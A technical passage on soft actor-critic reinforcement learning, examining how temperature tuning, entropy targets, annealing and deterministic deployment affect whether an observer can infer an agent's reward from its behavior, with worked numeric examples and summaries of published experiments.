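In a state that an agent has never visited, a tabular critic still has its initial values. If these are equal, the softmax is uniform. A new neural network usually gives similar but not identical values, so how random the agent looks depends on the temperature. If two actions differ by 0.02 only because of random initialization, the higher-rated one gets a probability of 52% at temperature 0.2 and 88% at 0.01. The network may also generalize wrongly from states it has seen and rate one action far above the others in a new state.

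If the critic overrates an action early in training, the agent takes it often and soon collects evidence against it. If the critic underrates an action, the agent rarely takes it, so it is slow to discover the error. At temperature 0.2, an agent choosing between two equally good actions picks the underrated one about once in 150 choices if the critic underrates it by 1, and about once in 22,000 if the critic underrates it by 2. The errors that last are therefore more likely to be underestimates of rare actions, although a neural network may correct some of them as it learns about similar actions.

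Farrahi and Mahmood studied agents that got stuck in this general way. They trained SAC to move a simulated two-joint arm to a series of goals, with a reward of 100 for each goal reached. In one condition the arm returned to its starting position every 50 steps, and in the other it never did. Without these resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm visited a narrower range of states and often stayed still or pressed against a joint limit for long periods.

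To find the cause, they removed the entropy term from the actor's objective and tried different critics. When they replaced the critic with a new random one at every step, the arm kept reaching goals. With a fixed random critic, it reached none in the second half of the run. It did about as badly with a critic that learned normally. In a separate test, an actor trained only on the entropy term kept reaching goals.

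Farrahi and Mahmood suggest that the critic rates some actions far above others and the actor overcommits to them. Two remedies support this explanation. Normalizing the activity inside the critic network, which they expected to reduce the spread of its values, restored the lost performance on the arm task and on a four-legged robot in a corridor. Switching to a fixed temperature whenever the average reward stopped rising did too. They also reported one run of each method on a real robot arm, where the temperature switch worked but normalization failed.

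The experiments link overcommitment to the critic, but they don't show that the critic's values were wrong, because Farrahi and Mahmood didn't compare them with the true values. Their explanation also concerns the spread of values across both states and actions, but only differences between actions in the same state affect the softmax.

An agent can be too random in one state and not random enough in another, so no single temperature describes its behavior. Suppose that in each of four states, the better of two actions has a true soft value 0.2 higher than the other. The agent's temperature is 0.2 and its actor matches the critic perfectly, but the critic has learned a different gap in each state. The last column gives the temperature an observer would infer if they knew the true gap.

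| State | Critic's gap | Probability of the better action | Inferred temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explored | 0.20 | 73% | 0.20 |
| Almost unvisited | 0.01 | 51% | 4.0 |
| Early overestimate of the better action | 1.00 | 99% | 0.04 |
| Early underestimate of the better action | −0.20 | 27% | None |

With equal amounts of data from all four states, the best-fitting single temperature is 0.39. At that temperature, a Boltzmann-rational agent would pick the better action 63% of the time in every state, but the actual agent's rate is different in all four. In the last state the agent prefers the worse action, which no positive temperature can explain.

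## Automatic temperature tuning

Most of the examples so far used a fixed temperature, such as 0.2. SAC developers often instead set a target for how random the agent should be and let the algorithm adjust the temperature to meet it. The trained agent may still be soft-optimal at its final temperature, but an observer can't find that temperature in the code.

### Entropy as a constraint

A good temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the agent improves. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) describes tuning it by hand for each task as critical but slow. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja and colleagues therefore replace the entropy bonus with a constraint. The agent maximizes expected reward, subject to this condition at every time step:

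average entropy ≥ target entropy

The entropy is averaged over the states the agent might be in at that step. This lets it vary between states, because an agent should act more randomly where the best action is uncertain and less randomly where one action is clearly better.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price, alpha, on the constraint and add this term to the reward at each step:

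alpha × (entropy − target)

For a fixed alpha, the part with the target is the same for every policy. The best policy is then the ordinary maximum entropy policy at temperature alpha, as *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out in applying the method to robots. The remaining task, called the dual problem, is to find the alpha at which this policy just meets the constraint. The algorithm does so by taking gradient steps to reduce this loss:

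loss = alpha × (average entropy − target)

With the policy held fixed, the slope of the loss with respect to alpha is the average entropy minus the target. If the entropy is −4 nats and the target is −6, the slope is 2, and a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers alpha by 0.02. Training then gives reward more weight relative to entropy, and the agent acts less randomly. If the entropy is below the target, alpha rises.

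The derivation by Haarnoja and colleagues works backwards from the last time step and gives each step its own temperature. The practical algorithm uses a single temperature, alpha, for all steps.

### What the default target implies

The usual target is −1 nat per action dimension, so −6 nats for a robot with six joints. The target can be negative because the actions are continuous. A Gaussian with standard deviation sigma has this entropy:

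entropy = 1.42 + log sigma

Ignoring squashing, an entropy of −1 nat corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.089 for actions scaled from −1 to 1. If the code instead measured entropy in physical units, with actions from −10 to 10, the same target would correspond to a standard deviation only a tenth as large relative to the range.

Suppose an agent has one action dimension and a soft Q-value of −(k/2)a², where a larger k penalizes errors more heavily. The softmax is then a Gaussian with variance alpha / k, where alpha is the temperature. To hold the standard deviation at 0.089, tuning must set alpha to 0.0079 × k, which is 0.079 when k = 10. An observer who assumed a temperature of 0.2 would divide 0.2 by the observed variance and infer a k of about 25 instead of 10.

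Because of squashing, a joint that pushes hard against its limit might have an entropy of −2 nats even if the underlying Gaussian is fairly wide. In a two-joint robot, the default target for both joints combined is −2. The other joint would then need an entropy of 0, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.24, instead of the 0.089 it would have if each joint had an entropy of −1.

The entropy target also matters when the agent can end an episode early. In the constrained problem, the added term is temperature × (entropy − target), which averages zero when the entropy equals the target, so it doesn't penalize staying alive. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) includes this full term in its Q-value formula, but SAC's critic includes only temperature × entropy. For a six-joint robot with an entropy of −6 nats and a temperature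 of 0.2, that is a penalty of 1.2 per step, or 120 over an endless episode with a discount factor of 0.99. An observer should use the critic's version of the term, because the constrained problem's version would predict a weaker incentive to end the episode.

### Why behavior can't reveal the scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every policy's expected reward by 10. The entropy constraint depends only on action probabilities, so the same policies satisfy it and the same one has the highest expected reward. The soft Q-values and alpha both scale by 10, so their ratio, which determines the softmax, stays the same.

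The quadratic example shows the difference from a fixed temperature:

| True k | Spread at fixed temperature 0.2 | Alpha after tuning | Spread after tuning | k inferred from the tuned agent, assuming 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.0079 | 0.089 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.079 | 0.089 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.79 | 0.089 | 25 |

*Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) notes that the ratio of temperature to reward scale determines how much the agent explores. The original SAC fixed the temperature, so developers could control randomness by rescaling the reward. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), which describes a controller for an underwater vehicle, explains that automatic tuning makes this rescaling unnecessary. Tuning saves developers work, but it also means that an observer can infer less about the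 reward scale from the agent's behavior.

Knowing the target entropy doesn't help an observer recover the scale, since an observer with enough data can already measure the agent's average entropy. An observer who has the training log can recover the scale because the log records alpha. In the last row of the table, dividing the logged alpha of 0.79 by the observed variance gives the correct k of 100.

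The invariance is exact only for the ideal solution. In a real run, alpha starts at a fixed value and takes time to adjust. If each update can change log alpha by at most 0.0003, alpha needs at least about 8,500 updates to fall from 1 to 0.079. During that time, agents with differently scaled rewards behave differently and collect different data, so they may end up with different policies.

### One temperature for different states

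With a single alpha, the agent can still be more precise in some states than in others. Suppose half the states have a k of 10 and half have a k of 250. Tuning settles at an alpha of 0.40, which gives standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.040. The entropies are −0.2 and −1.8 nats, which average −1. If actions don't affect later states, an observer who assumed the wrong temperature would get both values of k wrong by the same factor, but would correctly infer that one is 25 times the other.

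If each step had its own temperature, as in the original derivation, an observer could not recover even this ratio from the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent always encountered the forgiving state at the first step and the demanding one at the second. Each step would then have to meet the entropy target by itself, so the temperatures would be 0.079 and 1.98, and the standard deviation would be 0.089 at both steps. An observer who assumed a single temperature would conclude that precision mattered equally in the two states. Using one temperature for all steps departs from the derivation but brings the agent closer to the usual IRL model.

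In practice, the algorithm averages entropy over states from the replay buffer, not over the states the current agent visits. Suppose the buffer holds the two kinds of state equally often, but the trained agent now spends 90% of its time in the demanding ones. Its average entropy is then −1.64 nats, below the target of −1. Averaging over the states it now visits would have given an alpha of 1.44 instead of 0.40.

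This doesn't make the agent less Boltzmann-rational, since its policy can still be soft-optimal at a temperature of 0.40. But the final temperature depends on the history of the run, so an observer would need to know what was in the replay buffer, as well as the reward, the environment and the target entropy, to reconstruct it.

### Temperatures that are still moving

The textbook version of this method finds the best policy for the current alpha before changing alpha. Haarnoja and colleagues instead take one gradient step on each network and one on alpha. They note that such shortcuts can converge when the problem is convex. Problems with neural networks aren't convex, but they report that the method still works in practice.

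While alpha is changing, the actor may still reflect an older value. In the quadratic example, if alpha falls from 0.079 to 0.060 before the actor adjusts, an observer who uses the logged value of 0.060 would infer a k of 7.6 instead of 10.

The critic has a slower version of this problem. After alpha changes, the critic's Q-values still contain entropy bonuses calculated at earlier temperatures. Zhan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) that this moving target makes value learning less stable.

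When alpha changes, most of the resulting change in Q-values may not affect the policy. For a robot whose policy has an entropy of −6 nats at every step and a discount factor of 0.99, discounted future entropy totals −594 nats. If alpha falls from 0.2 to 0.1, all Q-values should rise by about 59. Until the critic is updated to reflect this, its estimates are too low by the same amount for every action, so the error doesn't change the softmax.

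The policy does change when actions lead to different amounts of future entropy. If one action leads to D more nats than another, the error in their log-odds is:

D × (old alpha / new alpha − 1)

If two actions differ by 1 nat in future entropy, halving alpha causes an error of 1 in their log-odds, so the odds of choosing the action with more future entropy are 2.7 times what they should be. Once alpha stops changing, further training gradually replaces the entropy bonuses calculated with its old values. The problem therefore mainly affects agents saved while alpha was still changing, which can only be checked in the training log.

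### Targets that the agent can't meet exactly

Haarnoja and colleagues expect the constraint to be tight, meaning that the entropy settles at the target, although this does not always happen. They reason that a deterministic policy can maximize reward, so an agent that optimizes only reward gains nothing from being more random than required.

In the L/R task, ties keep the agent random at any temperature alpha. Without discounting, its entropy is 0.50 nats at the first choice and 1.39 nats at the second, regardless of alpha. With a target of 0.3 nats, each update would lower alpha without changing what the agent does, so the logged temperature would mostly reflect how long training had run.

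Limits on the actor can have the same effect on alpha. If the network can't output a standard deviation below 0.1, its entropy can't fall below −0.88 nats per dimension, again ignoring squashing. The actor can't reach the default target of −1, so alpha keeps falling toward zero while the standard deviation stays at 0.1. The actor then no longer follows the softmax, which becomes narrower as alpha falls. An observer who used the logged alpha would infer a k that shrinks toward zero.

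With discrete actions, entropy is never negative. If a developer keeps the default target of −1, the constraint never binds and alpha falls toward zero there too. If the target is above the maximum entropy, such as 1 nat for two actions (where the maximum is 0.69), alpha rises without limit and the agent approaches uniformly random behavior.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) had a similar problem in *Soft Decomposed Policy-Critic*. They divided each dimension of a continuous action into bins, so a suitable target entropy depended on the number of bins. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.089 has an entropy of about 1.3 nats when the range from −1 to 1 has 20 bins, and 3.6 nats when it has 200. They added a correction for the number of bins to their definition of entropy.

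The entropy estimate can also be biased, like the lower bound in the critic of Thilges and colleagues. If an algorithm tuned alpha against a bound that was 0.3 nats too low per dimension, the agent's spread would be 35% wider than intended when the bound reached the target. In the quadratic example, alpha would be 82% higher.

### Constraining entropy over a whole trajectory

Zhan and colleagues change both the critic and the constraint. They train one critic to predict future reward and another to predict future entropy, and neither includes alpha. The actor's objective combines them:

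reward critic + alpha × (current entropy + entropy critic)

The soft objective is the same as in SAC, but a change in alpha takes effect immediately because there are no old entropy bonuses to replace. The critics can still lag behind the policy, which also changes with alpha.

Their constraint fixes the discounted sum of entropy over a trajectory, so the agent can act more randomly at some steps and less at others. The standard constraint applies to an average, so it also allows large differences between states, as the example with two values of k shows. Their criticism that the standard method demands the same randomness in every state therefore overstates the difference between the two methods.

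The trajectory constraint has a theoretical advantage for reward inference. Its ideal solution is exactly the discounted soft-optimal policy for a single alpha, so no separate temperatures have to be dropped. The practical algorithm is less exact because it adjusts alpha using states from the replay buffer instead of the states where trajectories start.

Zhan and colleagues built their algorithm, DSAC-E, on DSAC-T, a version of SAC whose critic learns a distribution of returns instead of an average. They trained agents for 1.5 million steps on eight simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation for six of the tasks. On the other two, the three algorithms performed equally or almost equally well.

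| Task | SAC | DSAC-T | DSAC-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9336 ± 696 | 10829 ± 243 | 12542 ± 280 |
| Ant | 6427 ± 805 | 7086 ± 261 | 8640 ± 57 |
| Walker2d | 6201 ± 264 | 6424 ± 147 | 7780 ± 137 |
| Hopper | 2483 ± 943 | 3660 ± 533 | 3901 ± 385 |
| HalfCheetah | 16573 ± 224 | 17025 ± 157 | 17904 ± 100 |
| Swimmer | 140 ± 14 | 138 ± 6 | 149 ± 0.3 |

The comparison with SAC includes the benefit of the different critic, so DSAC-T is the fairer baseline. Zhan and colleagues also removed their changes one at a time on Humanoid. Restoring the ordinary single-step constraint lowered the return from 12542 to 11786, and merging the two critics as well lowered it to 11455. The second drop is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so it is weak evidence that the moving critic target did much harm.

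These experiments measured return, not how closely the agents matched a softmax, and the entropy settings make that distinction important. For Humanoid and Walker2d, Zhan and colleagues multiplied the usual entropy target by 20, to an average of −20 nats per action dimension. Ignoring squashing, that would require a standard deviation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Saturated actions can also have very low entropy, but an agent probably couldn't meet this target in most states. If it couldn't, alpha would keep falling toward zero and the agent would become nearly deterministic.

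DSAC-E's return on Humanoid was highest with 20 times the usual target. It scored 12542 at that setting, compared with 11382 at the usual target, 12118 at ten times and 11747 at 30 times. The highest scores may therefore have come from agents whose choices would reveal very little about how much better one action was than another.

Zhan and colleagues also prove a bound on return, which has the form:

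return ≤ best soft-optimal agent's return + alpha × (that agent's entropy − entropy budget)

A smaller entropy budget raises this upper limit on return, but an agent's actual return can still fall anywhere below it. The limit also doesn't describe the shape of the agent's action distribution.

### Standard-deviation targets

A developer can also state the target as a standard deviation, which is easier to interpret than nats. *SCQ* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a target standard deviation of 0.1 before squashing for robots that begin with recorded demonstrations and then practice. For a Gaussian, this corresponds to an entropy of −0.88 nats per dimension, close to the usual default.

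SCQ differs from SAC more fundamentally because it replaces entropy with a score bounded between 0 and 1 per dimension. Wu and colleagues argue that negative entropy terms can destabilize training when data are limited. In one test, they trained agents to move an object with a simulated robot hand, using five seeds per method. With ordinary entropy and a target of −1 nat per dimension, the entropy terms became increasingly negative after about 28,000 steps, the critic's values then diverged, and the agents never succeeded. With the bounded score, training stayed stable and some attempts succeeded.

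The bounded score is a drawback for reward inference. With ordinary entropy, the bonus for an action grows without limit as the action becomes rarer, so the ideal policy gives every action some probability. SCQ's bonus has a ceiling, so its ideal policy can give a bad enough action zero probability. That policy isn't a softmax, even with a perfect actor and critic.

Wu and colleagues found that setting negative entropy terms to zero also helped, which suggests that avoiding negative values mattered more than the exact shape of the score. If so, adding a constant to ordinary entropy might have much the same effect. The constant would not change the softmax for a given critic, but it would change the critic's values in tasks where the agent can end the episode.

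The alpha in an SCQ log has a different meaning from a SAC temperature, so an observer can't compare the two without converting alpha. Wu and colleagues prove that dividing the score and its target by any constant, and multiplying alpha by the same constant, leaves the equilibrium unchanged. They add that the result doesn't apply to the path training takes to reach the equilibrium.

Another 2026 method has no temperature that sets the spread of actions. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that trains robots from camera images by trying random changes to a sequence of actions. It widens the changes when larger ones tend to earn more reward and narrows them when smaller ones do. An entropy term is added to keep the spread from collapsing too early. The final spread depends on how useful exploration was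 during training, so an observer can't treat it as the width of a softmax.

### Temperature floors

A minimum value for alpha keeps the agent from becoming almost deterministic. Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, set a minimum alpha of 0.018 when they trained SAC to steer a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipeline. The vehicle has eight thrusters, so the usual target entropy would be −8 nats, but they chose −1.8. Ignoring squashing, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.19 for each thruster.

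While alpha is at the floor, the agent behaves like one trained at a fixed temperature, and the reward scale affects its behavior again. In the quadratic example with this target, tuning would lower alpha below 0.018 if k were less than 0.48. If k is 0.25, the floor holds alpha at 0.018 and the standard deviation rises to 0.27. An observer who knows alpha is at the floor can divide 0.018 by the variance to recover the correct k, but can't tell from the code whether alpha ended at the floor or above it.

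Chin and colleagues multiply rewards by 0.1 when training the critic, so a temperature of 0.018 in the log is equivalent to 0.18 in the units of the original reward. An observer who missed this scaling would infer a reward ten times too small.

### Reading the temperature from a trained agent

Published temperature curves for trained agents are hard to find. Haarnoja and colleagues compared automatic tuning with a fixed temperature they chose separately for each task. Their charts show that automatic tuning worked well on every task, but the charts plot returns, not temperatures. Zhan and colleagues also plot returns. High returns from both versions don't show that their temperatures were similar.

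Someone who has the networks but not the log can estimate alpha by dividing the difference between two actions' Q-values by the difference between their log-probabilities. If the actor matches the critic's softmax, this ratio equals alpha for every pair of actions. In the quadratic example, any two actions of different size would give 0.079.

Actor error makes the temperature estimate unreliable. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the temperature was 0.5 and the actor didn't quite match its critic. Comparing A with B gives an estimate of 0.29, B with C gives 0.43, and A with C gives 0.38. The disagreement shows that the actor and critic don't match, but none of the estimates is close to the true temperature.

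## Lowered temperatures and deterministic deployment

Automatic tuning usually holds the target entropy constant throughout training. Some developers gradually lower the target, or the temperature itself, during training. Some also remove the remaining randomness when they test or deploy the agent. Both changes can increase reward, but the agent may then not match the soft-optimal policy at any temperature.

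### Why developers lower the temperature

Randomness is most useful early in training, when the critic is inaccurate and the agent needs to try many actions. Later it mainly reduces reward. A soft-optimal agent's discounted return can fall short of the best possible return by up to alpha × log n / (1 − gamma), where alpha is the temperature, n is the number of actions, and gamma is the discount factor. With nine actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum shortfall is 22 at temperature 0.1 and 2.2 at temperature 0.01.

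The choice of target entropy matters most when actions are discrete. *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (2019) adapted SAC to such tasks and tested it on Atari games. That paper suggested a constant target of 98% of the maximum entropy, according to *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor–Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021). In a game with nine actions, an agent at that target could take its most likely action only about 21% of the time if the other eight were equally likely, compared with 11% for random play. Xu and colleagues argue that most games have no good policy that random.

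With a low constant entropy target, alpha instead falls quickly, and the actor becomes nearly deterministic while its critic is still poor. The actor then recovers slowly, because its probabilities barely change with training once they are close to 0 or 1. With two actions, the slope of a probability with respect to the network's output is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.001 at 99.9%. This affects a Gaussian actor less, because its mean can move without its width changing.

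Xu and colleagues also plotted alpha during training. In the game MsPacman, the target entropy was 0.022 nats, 1% of the maximum, but the agent's entropy stalled near 0.1 nats and alpha fell exponentially toward zero. The same thing happens in the L/R task when the target is below the entropy that its ties produce. Xu and colleagues suggest that the entropy stalled because some actions in MsPacman have almost the same effect. Exact ties in value would explain the result, but near ties alone would not, because at a low enough temperature the policy almost always picks the higher-valued action. An actor that had stopped following its critic could also have kept the entropy high.

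### Target Entropy Scheduled SAC

Xu and colleagues' Target Entropy Scheduled SAC (TES-SAC) starts the target entropy at its maximum, log n, and lowers it in stages. The algorithm computes the actor's average entropy over each batch of 256 replayed states and tracks the running mean and standard deviation of that average. When the mean stays within 0.01 of the target and the standard deviation stays below 0.05 for a set number of steps, the algorithm multiplies the target by 0.9. The target falls below half its maximum after seven cuts and below 1% after 44. After each cut, the usual update lowers alpha until the entropy reaches the new target.

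They compared this schedule with three constant targets on 23 Atari games and LunarLander, a simple spacecraft landing task. Each agent trained for one million steps, with three runs per setting. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation for six of the tasks.

| Task | 98% of maximum | 50% | 1% | Scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | −218 ± 8 | 187 ± 58 | −252 ± 623 | 277 ± 5 |
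| Hero | 290 ± 194 | 481 ± 481 | 201 ± 300 | 1909 ± 1353 |
| MsPacman | 253 ± 2 | 1213 ± 98 | 1316 ± 410 | 1408 ± 39 |
| Alien | 197 ± 11 | 996 ± 384 | 641 ± 455 | 686 ± 102 |
| UpNDown | 325 ± 134 | 1186 ± 700 | 716 ± 886 | 208 ± 242 |
| CrazyClimber | 3561 ± 90 | 2036 ± 916 | 113 ± 80 | 4 ± 5 |

Xu and colleagues write that the schedule did best on eight of the 24 tasks, more than any constant target. In their full table of scores, however, the constant 50% target also did best on eight. The schedule led on Krull, one of its eight, by only one point out of more than 4,700, and it came last on four tasks. The schedule avoids having to choose a constant for each game, but the evidence that it improves scores overall is weak.

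The timing of the cuts seems to matter. On MsPacman, the schedule clearly beat a fixed timetable that lowered the target from 98% to 1% in four equal intervals. Changing the threshold for the standard deviation altered how fast the target fell but had little effect on the score.

### What later researchers changed

Later researchers offered other explanations for discrete SAC's poor results. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) attributes the poor results partly to sudden policy changes, which shift the entropy and so give the critic a rapidly moving target. Its remedies are a penalty that limits policy changes and a different way of combining the two critics.

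In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) blame discrete SAC's poor performance on the entropy bonus in the critic. They removed the bonus but kept the entropy term in the actor's objective and the automatic tuning of alpha. This change greatly improved on standard discrete SAC across 20 Atari games with five seeds each, and they report that it also beat TES-SAC and the 2022 method. The constant entropy target may therefore not have been the main problem.

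Removing the entropy bonus from the critic also changes the policy the agent learns. As with Diffusion Q-Sampling, perfect training would produce the variant that Chan and colleagues use, not the soft-optimal policy.

*Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024) still anneals, lowering the weight of the actor's entropy bonus linearly to zero and keeping it there until training ends. During that final phase, the objective no longer rewards randomness. Any randomness left in the actor depends on when training stopped, so an observer can't infer a temperature from it.

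### The limit of zero temperature

Haarnoja and colleagues state that the maximum entropy objective becomes the ordinary one as the temperature alpha goes to zero, and that the policy gives equal probability to actions that seem equally attractive. In the L/R task, L and R earn the same reward, but the soft-optimal agent picks R 80% of the time at every temperature. The two actions would be equally attractive only if they also led to the same amount of future entropy.

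*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* examines the zero-temperature limit when the objective penalizes KL divergence from a reference policy. With finitely many states and actions, the soft-optimal policy converges in this limit, provided that some optimal policy has a finite penalty. It converges to the policy with the smallest total discounted penalty among those that earn the highest reward. That policy may still favor some optimal actions over others.

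Beyond the finite case, the paper proves that the soft Q-values converge but leaves open whether the policies do, because the policy depends on Q-values divided by the temperature. Under the paper's main assumption, the soft Q-values differ from their limit by at most a constant times the temperature. Dividing this difference by the temperature gives a quantity that is bounded by the constant but need not converge as the temperature falls.

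With continuous actions, the limit can also fall short of the ordinary optimum. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and only exactly 0.5 earns a reward. The best return is 1, but a policy that spreads its probability over a range of actions will almost surely never choose exactly 0.5. Soft-optimal policies with a uniform reference therefore earn nothing at any temperature. This is an extreme case, and the paper notes that the problem disappears when the optimal Q-values are continuous.

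The paper demonstrates that soft Q-learning can treat optimal actions unequally, using a task with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. In one state both actions are optimal, but as the temperature fell the learned policy collapsed onto one of them. The exact solution can't collapse completely. With two actions and a uniform reference policy, future penalties can change the log-odds by at most log 2 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 6.24, so the other action keeps a probability of at least 1 in 513.

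### Separate temperatures for the critic and the actor

The paper's remedy uses two temperatures. The critic learns soft Q-values at a temperature sigma, and the actor takes their softmax at a higher temperature tau. Both temperatures go to zero, but sigma falls faster, so sigma / tau also goes to zero. The soft Q-values differ from their limit by at most a constant times sigma. The softmax divides this error by tau, so the error in the exponent is at most a constant times sigma / tau, which vanishes. The policy then converges to the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions. If the reference policy is uniform, all the optimal actions become equally likely.

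The L/R task shows the effect most simply with an entropy bonus. (A KL penalty from a uniform policy would make L and R equally likely at any pair of temperatures.) The critic's value for L is 1 and its value for R is 1 + sigma × log 4. Dividing the difference by tau gives:

probability of R = 4^(sigma / tau) / (1 + 4^(sigma / tau))

| sigma / tau | Probability of R |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 |
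| 1 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 16/17 |
| 10 | 0.999999 |

If sigma equals tau squared, the ratio of sigma to tau is tau, so the probability of R approaches 1/2 as both temperatures fall. If the two temperatures stay equal, the probability remains 4/5. If sigma stops falling while tau goes to zero, the probability approaches 1. The final policy therefore depends on how quickly each temperature falls, even though both actions earn the same reward.

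Ratios above 1 can arise by accident during annealing. If alpha has just halved, the ratio is 2 until the critic's entropy bonuses catch up. An SQL agent with discrete actions gets the full effect because it computes its softmax directly from the critic. When Xu and colleagues applied their schedule to SQL on the game Seaquest, the reward dropped to zero after the target entropy was cut. They explain that the sudden change in the softmax makes the critic's training target move quickly, whereas SAC's actor takes time to adjust. Actor error can therefore make annealing more stable in SAC. If the actor and the critic lag equally, the ratio stays near 1 and the agent resembles a soft-optimal agent at an earlier, higher temperature.

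In this task, the soft-optimal probability of R is 4/5 at every temperature, so an agent that picks R with probability 2/3 or 16/17 is not soft-optimal at any temperature. An observer can't correct for this by choosing a different alpha. Making the ratio small does, however, bring the agent close to another standard model, the softmax over ordinary Q-values, which picks R half the time.

These differences persist at low temperatures only when actions tie exactly. With a discount factor of 0.9, L is better than R, so a soft-optimal agent at temperature 0.01 picks R about once in 6,300 choices.

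Separate temperatures for the actor and critic can also make the result less sensitive to rounding. In another small task, *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* lowered the critic's temperature to 10⁻⁹ and set the actor's to either the same value or its square root. With equal temperatures, 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic produced different distributions of returns, whereas with separate temperatures both precisions approximated the intended distribution. A 32-bit rounding error of about 10⁻⁷ in a Q-value would shift an action's log-odds by 100 at temperature 10⁻⁹, but by only 0.003 at the square root of that temperature.

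The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a developer can't use it to choose how low to set the temperatures. The paper leaves adding the method to existing algorithms for future work.

### Deployment on the mean action

A developer can also remove the policy's randomness after training. When Haarnoja and colleagues compared algorithms on simulated control tasks, they tested SAC using the actor's mean action but left SQL's exploration noise on. The SAC scores therefore describe a deterministic policy, which is never optimal under the entropy-regularized objective. The comparison also favors SAC somewhat, since the noise could account for part of SQL's lower final performance.

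Using the mean usually makes sense if only reward matters. In the earlier quadratic example, sampling from the softmax loses an average of alpha / 2 per action dimension at each step, compared with always taking the best action. For a robot with six joints and a temperature of 0.2, the loss adds up to 600 over 1,000 steps, ignoring discounting.

The trained actor doesn't change, so someone who has the network can still read its mean and standard deviation in each state and compute the probability of actions that the deployed agent never takes. An observer who sees only the deployed agent's actions doesn't have that information.

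### Fitting a softmax to deterministic choices

Suppose action A is worth 1 more than action B, and the deployed agent picks A in all 100 recorded choices. If the observer knows this gap and fits the temperature, the log-likelihood is −31.3 at temperature 1, −12.7 at 0.5 and −0.005 at 0.1. It keeps rising toward 0 as the temperature falls, so the fitted temperature tends to zero, whatever temperature the developer used in training. If the observer instead fixes the temperature and fits the gap, the estimated gap grows without limit. In practice, either estimate depends on the observer's prior or on when the fitting procedure stops.

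With continuous actions, the likelihood has no upper limit. If the model's best action exactly matches the agent's, each halving of the softmax's standard deviation adds 0.69 per action dimension to the log-likelihood of every recorded choice.

Deterministic deployment also hides how the agent ranks the actions it doesn't take. In the earlier example with soft values of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, a soft-optimal agent at temperature 0.5 would pick B in about 245 of 1,000 choices and C in about 90, so an observer could infer that B is better than C. A deterministic agent picks A all 1,000 times, and swapping the values of B and C doesn't change the likelihood of those choices at any temperature. Records from other states can restore some of the ranking. If A is sometimes unavailable and the agent then picks B, the observer learns that B is better than C, but not by how much.

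The temperature fitted to a deterministic agent doesn't always go to zero, because the agent can make consistent mistakes. In the earlier example of a half-trained agent, the better action was worth 0.2 more in each of four states, but the critic preferred the worse action in one of them. An agent that always took its most likely action would be right in three states and wrong in the fourth. With equal amounts of data from each state, an observer who knew the true gap would fit a temperature of 0.2 / log 3, or 0.18. This is close to the training temperature of 0.2 only by coincidence, because the agent's choices aren't random and the fitted temperature reflects only how often its critic ranks the two actions wrongly.

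## How each deviation distorts the inferred reward

An observer who infers a reward from a trained agent's behavior treats every departure from the soft-optimal policy as information about that reward. Some departures change only the scale of the inferred reward, while others change the preferences it implies. We can distinguish the two kinds by writing the reward as a function of the action probabilities.

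### Recovering a reward from a policy

A soft-optimal agent picks action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / alpha), so its soft Q-value is alpha × log π(a|s) + V(s). The soft Q-value is also the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. Equating the two gives an inversion formula:

r(s, a) = alpha × log π(a|s) + V(s) − gamma × E[V(s′)]

The observer can estimate π from behavior but can't see V, and any choice of V gives a reward that fits π. The observer can set V to an arbitrary number in each state and compute r from the formula. The soft Q-values are then alpha × log π + V, and their softened maximum is V because the probabilities add up to 1. V therefore solves the soft Bellman equation, and π is exactly soft-optimal for that reward.

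In the L/R task at temperature 1, setting V to 0 everywhere gives inferred rewards of −1.61 for L, −0.22 for R and −1.39 for each final action. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 1. Both routes total −1.61 under the inferred reward and 1 under the true one, so all policies have the same expected total reward under each.

Changing V is an example of potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average. An observer who knows the temperature, the discount factor and the environment can therefore recover the correct ranking of policies from a soft-optimal agent,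 even without knowing V.

The ambiguity matters when the discount factor or the dynamics change. If the discount factor in the L/R task falls to 0.9, L becomes better by 0.1 under the true reward, but R becomes better by 0.14 under the inferred one. If R instead ends the task immediately, L becomes better by 1 under the true reward, but R becomes better by 1.39 under the inferred one.

### Narrowing down the reward

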